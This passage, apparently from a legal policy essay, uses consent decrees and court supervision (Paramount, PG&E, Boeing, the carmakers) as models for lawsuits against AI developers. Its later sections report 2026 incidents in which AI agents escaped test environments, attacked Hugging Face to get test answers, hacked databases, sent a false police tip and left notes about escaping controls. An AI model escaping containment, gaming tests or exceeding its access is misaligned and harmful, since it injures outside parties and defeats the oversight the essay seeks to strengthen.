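Most requests to end a decree are much less dramatic. Under the Judgment Termination Initiative, which began in 2018, the Justice Department listed the open-ended judgments it thought obsolete, took public comments for 30 days and asked the courts to end them. Judges ended hundreds of these judgments with few objections, and often nobody had much reason to object.

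There is little evidence about the effects. When an old ban on price-fixing ends, a company that fixes prices can still be prosecuted, but the government can no longer go straight to contempt proceedings. That makes no difference if the company dissolved in 1950, but it might if the company still dominates its market. The department chose which judgments to describe as obsolete.

The Paramount decrees followed a 1948 Supreme Court decision upholding findings that the major Hollywood studios had conspired to fix ticket prices and control which cinemas showed their films. The decrees required the five studios with large cinema chains to separate those chains from their film distribution businesses. They also banned block booking, in which a studio makes a cinema take weaker films to get the one it wants. In November 2019 the Justice Department asked to end the decrees. Judge Analisa Torres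 agreed in August 2020, but she kept the bans on block booking and on certain deals with whole cinema chains for another two years so that the industry could adjust.

The argument for an update was strong. In the 1940s a typical cinema had one screen, and the studios controlled most of the best cinemas. By 2019 people watched films at multiplexes and at home, and Disney, one of the largest distributors, had never been under the decrees. Independent cinemas objected that block booking could return and leave them with no screens for smaller films. They had an interest in keeping the protection, but their concern could still be valid, and the two-year delay addressed part of it.

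The effects of ending the decrees are hard to measure because the pandemic had closed cinemas just before. Sony's purchase of the Alamo Drafthouse cinema chain in 2024 looks like a consequence, but Sony had also owned the Loews chain in the 1990s, while the decrees were still in force. The economist Ricard Gil studied ticket prices from 1945 to 1955 and found that studio-owned cinemas had charged less than independent ones, so the original separation of studios from cinemas may have raised some prices. That would be a reason to have ended the ban on ownership much earlier, but it has little bearing on block booking.

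### When a judge's consent mattered

Judges had to approve both the HPE settlement and the end of the Musical.ly decree. If Judge Wu refuses to end the Musical.ly decree, the company stays under supervision, whereas HPE might have kept Juniper with no conditions at all if Judge Pitts had rejected the settlement. A judge therefore has far more power to protect an existing decree than to improve a new one. Anyone negotiating an AI decree should get the important terms in at the start and not count on the court to add them during review.

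The quality of the judge's information matters too. In the HPE case, the states questioned witnesses and found the undisclosed meetings. In the TikTok case, the two parties agreed, and Wu had to notice for himself that they had given him no evidence; another judge might have signed. An AI decree could make this less a matter of luck by requiring anyone who wants to remove a safety term to file evidence, and by giving the monitor or a group of states the right to oppose the request.

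Requiring a judge's consent stops officials from quietly releasing a company, but as Meta's case shows, it can also stop them from tightening an order when they find a new danger. Three and a half years would be far too long to wait for a new AI safety test. To avoid such a delay, the parties could let the supervisor add tests of an agreed kind immediately, subject to a later appeal, but require a judge's approval before removing any. A developer would probably demand a limit on how many tests the supervisor could add, which seems fair.

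None of this protects a decree from neglect. Officials who want to help a company can leave every term in place and not enforce them, without anyone's permission. The monitor could make this more visible by filing regular public reports with the court, with trade secrets removed. But a judge who reads about a violation can't make the Justice Department pursue it, which is another reason to include states as plaintiffs, as in the Google search case.

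## Can court supervision prevent physical harm? Utilities, aircraft and cars

A decree could require a judge's consent before anyone removed a safety test, but that would be of little use if court supervision didn't prevent accidents. The commercial orders over ASCAP, AT&T, Microsoft and Google offer almost no evidence about whether it does. Courts have also dealt with companies whose products hurt people, though mostly under other kinds of order.

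| Company | Legal form | Who set the terms | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas and Electric, 2017–2022 | Criminal probation after a conviction | A judge | It reached the legal limit of five years |
| Boeing, 2021–2025 | Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors and Boeing | Prosecutors declared a breach, then made a new deal |
| American carmakers, 1969–1987 | Antitrust consent decree | The Justice Department and the carmakers, with a judge's approval | The parties relaxed it in 1982, and it expired five years later |

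Three cases can't show how often court supervision prevents harm. People remember these because something went badly wrong or the parties fought for years, while accidents that a supervisor prevents may go unrecorded. Only the carmakers were under a consent decree. A fuller comparison would include decrees about dangerous products, such as the one a federal court approved in 1988 for all-terrain vehicles. By 1991, according to Gesell's *Memorandum on Motion to Intervene*, consumer and paediatric groups were calling that decree ineffective and asking the court to strengthen it. The three cases are more useful for showing which powers a judge had to deal with a danger and which the judge lacked.

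### Pacific Gas and Electric on probation

In 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian utility, exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. A jury convicted PG&E of six felonies in 2016, and its five years of probation began in January 2017 (Dalton, 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*).

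Probation is part of a criminal sentence, so Judge William Alsup could add conditions without PG&E's agreement. He could also respond to new dangers more freely than a judge bound by the wording of a settlement. Although PG&E's crimes concerned gas pipes, much of his supervision came to deal with trees falling on power lines.

California law required PG&E to keep trees clear of its lines, and the company had fallen far behind over several decades. After it caused 17 of the Wine Country fires in 2017, Alsup proposed that the company shut off power before windstorms on any line with dangerous trees beside it. PG&E objected, partly because its customers depended on electricity. Alsup reluctantly decided to urge the plan rather than order it, according to his closing assessment, *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District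 of California, 2022).

PG&E later adopted a shutoff programme of its own. Its local distribution lines caused no fires in 2019 despite severe windstorms, although one of its long-distance transmission lines started the huge Kincade Fire. The shutoffs almost certainly prevented some fires, since PG&E's own photographs showed hundreds of trees and branches lying on lines it had turned off. Luck could also partly explain a single good year. Alsup's pressure may have helped, but PG&E had other reasons to act by then, including the 2018 Camp Fire, over which it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter.

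Customers complained about the shutoffs, and PG&E relaxed its criteria so that more lines stayed on. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line during a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. Because the shutoffs were voluntary, PG&E could relax the criteria without asking Alsup, who learned of the change only afterwards. The company would have needed his permission if he had made the shutoffs a condition of probation.

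Alsup required PG&E to hire and train at least 30 of its own tree inspectors. The company had relied almost entirely on contractors, whose work was often sloppy, and it blamed them in court when a tree they had missed started a fire. PG&E serves 70,000 square miles, according to Claims Journal's *PG&E's Criminal Probation to End Amid Ongoing Safety Worries* (2022), so 30 inspectors would each have had more than 2,300 square miles to cover. Alsup later regretted not requiring more. He estimated that PG&E was still at least seven years from catching up when its probation ended.

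#### The Dixie Fire

At dawn on July 13, 2021, PG&E learned that two of the three customers on a ten-mile line had lost power. Either a fallen tree or a bird could have caused this. Workers took more than nine hours to reach the fault, partly because of roadworks that PG&E wasn't responsible for, and the company left the line on throughout. A tree was leaning on a live wire, and it slowly heated up until it caught fire. The fire became the second largest in California's history.

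Alsup blamed a culture of keeping the power on until someone had confirmed a danger. Econlib objects that PG&E had promised its customers electricity and that they value it. That is a good reason not to cut power to large areas whenever the wind rises, but it is a weak defense of PG&E here. The only customer still receiving power was a railway with battery backup, so turning off the line would have inconvenienced nobody.

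AI developers can face a similar choice, as OpenAI did when its engineers saw unauthorised traffic from its AI agents. A decree could require a developer to pause its agents if it could not explain such traffic within a fixed number of hours. A judge could enforce that rule without deciding how dangerous the agents were.

#### The end of probation

By Alsup's count, PG&E started at least 31 wildfires during its probation, and they burned nearly 1.5 million acres and killed 113 people. Precedent seemed to prevent him from extending probation past five years. He invited prosecutors to ask for an extension anyway, ABC10 reported, but they declined, and he would not act without them. The court-appointed monitor had raised alarms about wildfire prevention two months earlier, according to KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'*.

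After five years of telling PG&E how to behave, Alsup wrote in January 2022, "I must acknowledge failure." He called the company a "continuing menace to California" and suggested a structural remedy, splitting it into at least two utilities, with one serving the areas at greatest risk of fire.

PG&E's record on probation is discouraging for anyone who wants a judge to supervise a dangerous company. But nobody knows how many fires there would have been without Alsup's supervision, and he inherited a problem that California's safety laws had failed to prevent for decades. Dalton notes that PG&E also received a state safety certificate after meeting the statutory requirements, so even an agency that can supervise a company indefinitely may ask too little of it.

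### Boeing's agreement with prosecutors

Boeing's case began when the company misled a safety regulator. Its 737 Max had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provisionally chose a fairly light level of required pilot training because they believed MCAS would activate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing then changed the software so that it could also activate at much lower speeds, including during take-off and landing, and deliberately hid the change from those staff.

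The FAA's final report on training for the Boeing 737 MAX did not mention MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, and airlines around the world followed the report's guidance. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. This account comes from *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Higginson, 2023), an opinion of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. An AI developer could similarly mislead its evaluators by letting them test a model and then changing it before release.

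In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. In this kind of contract, prosecutors put a charge on hold and later ask the court to dismiss it if the company meets certain conditions. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay airlines $1.77 billion, set up a $500 million fund for the victims' families and run a programme to prevent and detect fraud. The prosecutors themselves would check its compliance for three years.

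Prosecutors had not consulted the families. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in February 2023 that this violated the families' legal rights, but that he had no authority to revise the agreement. In December 2023, the Fifth Circuit agreed that judges cannot review the substance of such deals. A judge must approve the delay to the trial, but mainly to check that the parties are not using the agreement to evade the legal time limits.

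On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a door plug detached from a 737 Max in flight, as a lawyer for the families recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In May the Justice Department announced that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. The agreement let the department alone decide whether Boeing had breached it, so no court had to decide whether the department was right.

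The alleged breach concerned Boeing's fraud controls because the agreement covered fraud. In principle, Boeing could have been honest with the FAA and still have built an unsafe plane. Similarly, an AI developer could build an unsafe system without violating an order that only prohibited it from misleading evaluators.

#### What the judge could refuse

Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and serve a term of probation. O'Connor had the power to reject the plea deal and did so that December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of independent monitor. The department responded in May 2025 with a deal that involved no conviction. Boeing would pay the maximum fine, add to the victims' fund, improve its compliance and choose its own consultant in place of an independent monitor.

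O'Connor disliked this deal even more. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he agreed with the families' objection that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He called the department's claim that it might lose at trial "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession. But under Fifth Circuit precedent, he could refuse to dismiss the charge only if the prosecutors had acted in bad faith or given no real reasons. He found neither, and dismissed the charge in November 2025.

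The department argued that the deal would bring immediate benefits and finality. According to Fortune (2025), its lawyers also said that the families of 110 victims either supported settling before trial or did not oppose the deal. Other families appealed. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had made any challenge to the 2021 agreement moot, and that the victims' rights statute gave the court no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The department can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new deal within two years, but the department alone will again decide whether to do so.

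After Judge O'Connor rejected a deal with a weak monitor, Boeing and the Justice Department made one with no independent monitor. In the HPE case, Judge Pitts had worried that rejecting a partial remedy might leave none, and the Boeing outcome makes that worry look more realistic. A consent decree would still have protected the public more than Boeing's agreement did, because the department would have needed a judge's approval to end it early and Boeing would have risked contempt by breaking it.

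### When carmakers could not share pollution research

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of agreeing since at least 1953 not to compete on pollution controls. Among other things, they had allegedly agreed to install the equipment only on a shared date, and then agreed three times to delay it. Time noted in its report on the lawsuit that the government had itself encouraged carmakers to work together on the problem.

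The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation, and the carmakers admitted nothing. Several states and cities tried to block the settlement because a judgment against the carmakers would have helped their own claims for damages. The judge refused to let them join the case (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, C.D. Cal. 1970).

The decree banned the alleged conspiracy and required free licences for certain patents. It also imposed two unusual restrictions for ten years, which the court could extend. Carmakers could not agree to exchange unpublished technical information about pollution devices, and they could not file most kinds of joint statement with the agencies that set emission and safety standards.

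*United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (Anderson, 1981) sets out the government's reasoning. Few customers would pay extra for a cleaner car, so carmakers had little reason to compete on pollution. If they shared their progress, they could all work at the pace of the slowest. If they kept it secret, one company might make a breakthrough and persuade regulators to adopt a standard that its rivals couldn't meet without buying a licence. Separate statements to regulators would also give a more honest picture of what was possible.

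The same thing could happen in AI. A developer with a good safeguard might tell a regulator that it was practical, while the industry would call it too difficult in a joint statement. But secrecy also stops engineers at different companies from solving a problem together, so the company with the worst safeguards may repeat everyone else's mistakes.

By 1979 District Judge Jesse Curtis thought the carmakers needed to cooperate. They now had to save fuel as well as cut pollution, and technology that helped with one sometimes made the other harder. The Justice Department had already approved a deal in which General Motors would supply Chrysler with prototype emission systems and engineers. President Carter also wanted the carmakers to take part in joint research, which Curtis thought would require them to exchange the kind of information the decree covered. Curtis first extended the two restrictions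 for ten years, then reversed himself and let them lapse.

The appeals court overturned that ruling in 1981 without deciding whether cooperation was a good idea. The decree said that the government could "apply" for an extension but gave no test for granting one, so the court told Curtis to work out what the parties had expected in 1969. An AI decree that restricted the sharing of research could avoid this problem by stating when the restriction should end.

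The Justice Department then changed its position and agreed not to renew the restrictions. The Center for Auto Safety, an outside group, pointed out that the parties had skipped the public steps that the Tunney Act requires, and Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, set the agreement aside for that reason. A relaxed decree took effect in November 1982, more than three years after Curtis first decided that the restrictions were out of date.

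The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed joint research and joint statements but still banned agreements to delay pollution devices or to stop a company from filing its own statement with a regulator. Carmakers also had to send the government copies of some riskier agreements, such as those restricting publicity about their research. The modified judgment seems better designed than the original because it let engineers cooperate while keeping the ban on collusive delay.

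Even the 1969 version let carmakers share basic research and methods for testing devices. Similar exceptions in an AI decree would let developers share ways of testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The exceptions might not cover the most useful information, such as how one developer trained its model to refuse to help.

Copying the 1982 terms would create another problem. The carmakers' alleged agreements were harmful because they delayed pollution controls. An agreement between AI developers to delay a dangerous model could protect the public, but it could also look like an illegal agreement not to compete. Chatbot subscribers are already suing four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. A decree would have to specify which delays it allowed and who could approve them.

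A government's involvement in a deal may not remove the legal risk. Barringer writes that the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW after they negotiated a compromise on emissions with California. An investigation alone can make companies more cautious about the next agreement.

It is hard to tell whether the 1969 decree made the air cleaner, because President Nixon signed the Clean Air Act only 14 months later (Legal Planet, 2017). Any progress in the 1970s could have come from the law, the decree or both.

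### Why a later correction is not enough

When a judge corrects an interim music fee that was too low, the songwriters have had to wait, but money can put them roughly where they should have been. A court that sets prices can therefore take the time to hear all the evidence, and an appeal can correct its mistakes.

Money can help the survivors of a disaster, but it can't undo the deaths and often arrives late. When PG&E's probation ended, almost all the survivors of its fires were still waiting for compensation, and many hundreds who had lost their homes were living in travel trailers. Boeing set up its fund for families nearly two years after the second crash.

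People harmed by smog had even less success. Twenty-two states, along with local governments and individuals, brought antitrust suits against the carmakers, but courts dismissed them, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). In an earlier ruling in the same litigation, also called *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the carmakers argued that a court could act only against their conduct, which the decree had already stopped. On that view, a court could do nothing about damage that continued after the conspiracy ended.

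Compensating the victims of an AI disaster could be even harder. The victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. A developer also can't pay more than it has, which makes the threat of damages a weaker deterrent. If a $50 billion accident would bankrupt the company, it has no extra financial reason to avoid a $500 billion one.

Supervision therefore has to work before the harm occurs, when the evidence is usually weakest. Alsup argued that PG&E should have considered how bad a fire could be as well as how likely it was. Suppose turning off a power line costs $100,000, and leaving it on carries a 1% chance of a fire that does $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, 100 times the cost of turning it off. Yet 99 times out of 100 there would have been no fire even if the line had stayed on, and the company could complain that the shutoff was unnecessary.

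A judge who wants clear and convincing evidence of a fire will leave that line on. The parties to an AI decree would have to weigh these risks in advance, by agreeing which warning signs require a pause even when the developer is probably right that nothing is wrong. They would also have to count the harm a pause can do. Most delays cost a developer some sales, which a court could in principle make up later, but delaying a model that finds medical treatments could also lead to deaths. Automatic pauses are easiest to justify where the possible harm is enormous and the pause is short, as it would have been on the Dixie line.

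## How a decree over an AI developer could come about

A judge can write an automatic pause into an order only after somebody sues. The plaintiff needs standing, which in federal court means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. State courts set their own standing rules, which are sometimes looser. The plaintiff also needs a legal claim, such as deception or an illegal merger, because an AI developer doesn't break the law just by being powerful or alarming people. The terms of any decree have to be connected to that claim.

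The connection between a decree's terms and the lawsuit behind it can be fairly loose if the defendant agrees. The U.S. Supreme Court's leading case on this is Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland (1986). An organisation of black and Hispanic firefighters had sued Cleveland for discrimination, and the city accepted a decree that divided 66 promotions to lieutenant equally between minority and other firefighters. The firefighters' union objected that federal employment law stopped judges from ordering promotions for people who had not themselves suffered discrimination. The justices held, 6–3, that this limit on what a judge could impose did not apply to terms the city had accepted.

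A consent decree must resolve a dispute that the court has the power to hear, fall within the general scope of the complaint, and further the aims of the law behind the complaint. The parties can't agree to do something illegal or to impose duties on anyone who hasn't consented.

Suppose a state sues a developer for lying about how it contains its test models. After a trial, a judge might order the developer to stop lying. In a settlement, the developer could also agree to accept outside inspectors and report every model escape within a day, since both would make further deception harder. A promise to share its technology with rivals would probably fall outside the scope of the complaint. Tests for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon might fall within it, depending on how broadly the state had described the danger.

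These conditions apply to federal courts, but most of the important safety suits against AI developers are in state courts. California judges can enter an agreed judgment and keep the power to enforce it, so the result could be much the same as a federal consent decree.

### The 2026 escapes from test environments

Until 2026, a plaintiff worried about frontier AI would mostly have had to sue over predicted harm. That July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the attack was meant to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

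The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* records OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports of such problems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the reports, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. An Anthropic model reportedly sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic's Claude reportedly bypassed a paywall on Georgia's vote counts.

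These incidents vary a lot in seriousness. Getting past a paywall does little damage, and many of the 80 losses of control may have hurt nobody. But some incidents have identifiable victims, which makes it much easier to bring a case. Hugging Face has the most obvious injury. As a private company, though, it could reasonably settle for money and a promise to leave its servers alone, which would protect nobody else.

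### Two private lawsuits

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and from letting AI systems direct research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

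The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff sue only if it has lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say the threat from these companies made them divert resources from other work. This argument could succeed, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one in 2023 from a medical association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, although the cost of the lawsuit itself didn't count. The nonprofits had good reason to choose a state court, because in 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected much the same argument from doctors' groups challenging approval of an abortion drug.

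The nonprofits' legal claim is harder to establish. Their complaint challenges five practices, including recursive self-improvement and the pursuit of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). It quotes executives' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about a danger, but they don't show that building a more capable model is illegal. Without a law against it, a trial judge would probably hesitate to stop most of an industry.

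The companies could settle on terms short of a freeze, such as outside checks before they let AI systems run their research. Because the complaint covers five developers and many kinds of catastrophe, it could support a broader decree than any of the other cases. But the companies will concede very little if they expect to win.

The second suit could push developers in the opposite direction. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued the companies in federal court. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and think a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

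Paying for a product that gets worse is a conventional antitrust injury, so standing may be one of the easier parts of this case, provided the slowdown has happened or is about to. An agreement looks harder to prove, because four executives publicly endorsing the same idea shows only that they share an opinion. The subscribers will need evidence that the companies committed to acting on it.

A decree from this case would have to further the aims of antitrust law. The obvious term is a ban on coordinating the pace of development, which would raise the same problem as copying the carmakers' ban on joint delay. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation. A careful decree could also list the safety work that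 developers may do together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows more of this joint work than people assume.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general seem most likely to obtain a decree soon. They sue on the public's behalf, so under laws like California's they don't have to show that they lost anything. In August 2026, fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). California subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16.

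California claims that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. The deception claim supports terms about honest disclosure, and the nuisance claim supports terms about isolating and monitoring test models. Together they could justify a fairly demanding decree about what happens inside OpenAI before a release, but they give much less support to one about what customers do with a model afterwards.

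Nuisance law has long covered problems like smoke and blocked roads, but courts disagree about how far it extends to modern products. In 2017, a California appeals court applied it to former makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million two years later. California's case against OpenAI may be simpler in one respect, because OpenAI was running the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face.

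The state's bargaining power depends partly on how a court would count violations. The state can ask for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each deceived person as a separate violation, and a million deceived users would bring the maximum to $5 billion.

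OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, but promised to work with the attorney general on industry-wide standards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has already announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. The easiest settlement would turn those steps into a court order. That would be an improvement, but OpenAI would have written most of its own decree. California would do better to add a right of inspection, especially since the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts and redacted documents.

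On October 14, eight other states filed separate suits over different harms, mostly involving children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. That demand is a poor fit for a claim about misleading parents, and a judge could easily refuse it after a trial, but OpenAI could still agree to some version of it in a settlement. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion child-safety settlement with Meta, so the states have recent evidence that a large technology company will pay to end such a case.

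Florida has asked for the fastest action. It sued OpenAI in June, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28 the state asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. Its lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion was still pending in mid-November.

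If Florida wins that order, OpenAI will have a strong reason to negotiate, because it would be under restrictions before any trial. Bot Mutiny relays a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since Fortune had already reported one two days before the September motion, after agents escaped again.

#### What the Paramount settlement offers as a model

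State attorneys general can negotiate a consent decree without the Justice Department. On July 13, 2026, twelve states sued in federal court to stop Paramount from buying Warner Bros., alleging that the merger would reduce competition in three markets. Ten weeks later, the states and the companies filed the State of California's proposed *Consent Decree* (2026). The companies denied breaking the law but agreed to sell several cable channels, including Comedy Central and BET. They also agreed to release at least 30 films a year in cinemas for two years and at least 32 a year for the next three.

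Consent can add terms like the film quota. A judge who found the merger illegal would normally just block it, and would be very unlikely to tell a studio how many films to make. The decree also provides for a compliance monitor, a trustee and a committee of up to five attorneys general's offices to supervise the companies on behalf of all twelve states. It needs the judge's approval, but not Tunney Act review.

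An AI decree could copy the committee and the monitor, but the speed would be harder to copy. Paramount wanted to complete a purchase, so each month of litigation was expensive, whereas OpenAI can keep selling ChatGPT while California's case proceeds. The twelve states could also sue together because they all had the same federal antitrust claim in the same court. Consumer protection claims come from each state's own statute, and OpenAI now faces ten states in ten separate cases. Unless the states coordinate, OpenAI could end up with several decrees that define an escape or a safeguard differently.

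Film releases are also easy to count. The states would need terms for OpenAI that an inspector could check almost as easily, such as a ban on unapproved internet connections in test environments.

### OpenAI's promises to Delaware and California

Delaware and California already had commitments from OpenAI before the agents escaped. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the change. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection that depended on OpenAI's commitments, and California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

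Under these arrangements, the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) keeps the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. When the directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes and can halt a model's release. OpenAI also promised to tell Delaware in advance about significant changes to its governance.

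On paper, a committee that can stop a release is stronger than anything in the Google search judgment. But neither arrangement with OpenAI is a court order, so if OpenAI broke a commitment, an attorney general would have to start a new case, probably under charity or corporate law or, in California, by treating the memorandum as a contract. The written commitments would make that case easier to argue, since OpenAI could hardly claim not to have known what the state expected.

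The committee is also made up of OpenAI's own directors. A power to halt releases is of little use if the accident happens during testing. California's November suit relies on unfair competition and nuisance law instead of the memorandum. Charity law is better suited to disputes over money and control. In May 2026, for instance, a letter quoted by ArcaMax invoked California's procedures for approving a nonprofit's self-dealing transactions.

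California could use its lawsuit to fix some of this by seeking OpenAI's agreement to a court order that includes the 2025 commitments and extends the committee's power to training and internal tests. OpenAI has already accepted most of the substance, so this might be one of the easier things for the state to get.

### Federal cases

The FTC probably has the most suitable law of any federal agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from about 2024, suggests treating careless AI development as unfair. The FTC took a similar approach to data security, suing companies one by one for failing to protect customers' data. Most settled by agreeing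 to specified security practices and outside audits. In a few cases, companies had to delete models they had built with illegally collected data.

The FTC would not have to wait for a disaster, because likely harm is enough for it to act. In October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny, citing Axios. A case could follow, and either company might settle to avoid a public trial about its failures.

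The memorandum presents this route as a stopgap and repeats a criticism that Section 5 is an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development. The FTC is a natural agency to handle the deception of customers, but not an AI agent's random attack on a foreign hospital. To keep a later commission from cancelling the order, as one did with Rytr's, the FTC would have to sue in court and put every important duty in the judge's order, which it failed to do clearly with Facebook.

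Antitrust law rightly ranks lower in the memorandum. The Justice Department could sue if a developer bought a close rival or used exclusive contracts to keep others from getting chips or customers. The resulting decree would be better suited to disputes about access and prices than to safety, although the parties might justify a few safety terms, such as security standards for a rival that receives the developer's data.

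Politics is an obstacle to both kinds of federal case. President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as Swenson notes, though he has expressed some openness to guardrails. The Democrats who won control of Congress in November can pass bills or hold hearings, but they cannot make the Justice Department file a lawsuit.

### Binding commitments in Europe

The European Union has a procedure that resembles a consent decree but involves no judge. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk, and can then request safeguards or restrict the model's sale. Before taking either step, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the model's provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

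The provider avoids a harsher measure, and the Commission gets terms more quickly than it could if the provider contested them. No plaintiff has to prove an injury. But the Commission itself investigates, negotiates and supervises, and a court becomes involved only if someone challenges its decision.

European antitrust regulators have used similar commitments for years, with mixed results. In 2009 Microsoft promised to show Windows users in Europe a screen offering them a choice of browsers. It left the screen out of one version of Windows for fourteen months, so about 15 million people didn't see it, and the European Commission fined the company €561 million in 2013. The episode suggests that a commitment can fail for over a year even when any user with a new computer could have noticed, and a lapse inside an AI developer's test environment would be much harder to see.

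The Commission may soon be able to use its newer power. By October 2026, its AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The investigations could lead to commitments, fines or no action.

The companies have a reasonable legal defence. The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could reply that a test which attacks a real company falls outside it. But "testing in real-world conditions" has a technical definition, and its drafters had planned trials in mind, not escapes. If the companies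 are right, the Act would apply to a dangerous model only after release, which is too late to prevent accidents like the one in July.

### Developers outside the case

Each of these routes would leave something important unsupervised.

| Route | Developers it would miss | Harms it would miss or handle badly | Where it would have little force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's suit | All except OpenAI | Most misuse after release | Possibly tests run outside California |
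| The nonprofits' suit | Any outside the five corporate groups they sued | Few, if a court accepted every claim | Developers with no American business |
| The subscribers' suit | Any outside the four companies they sued | Accidents and misuse | Slowdowns agreed abroad with little effect on American customers |
| Federal antitrust case | Any that has not restricted competition | Accidents and misuse | Conduct with little effect on American markets |
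| FTC case | Any the FTC does not sue | Weapons and other security threats | Harm abroad with no link to the United States |
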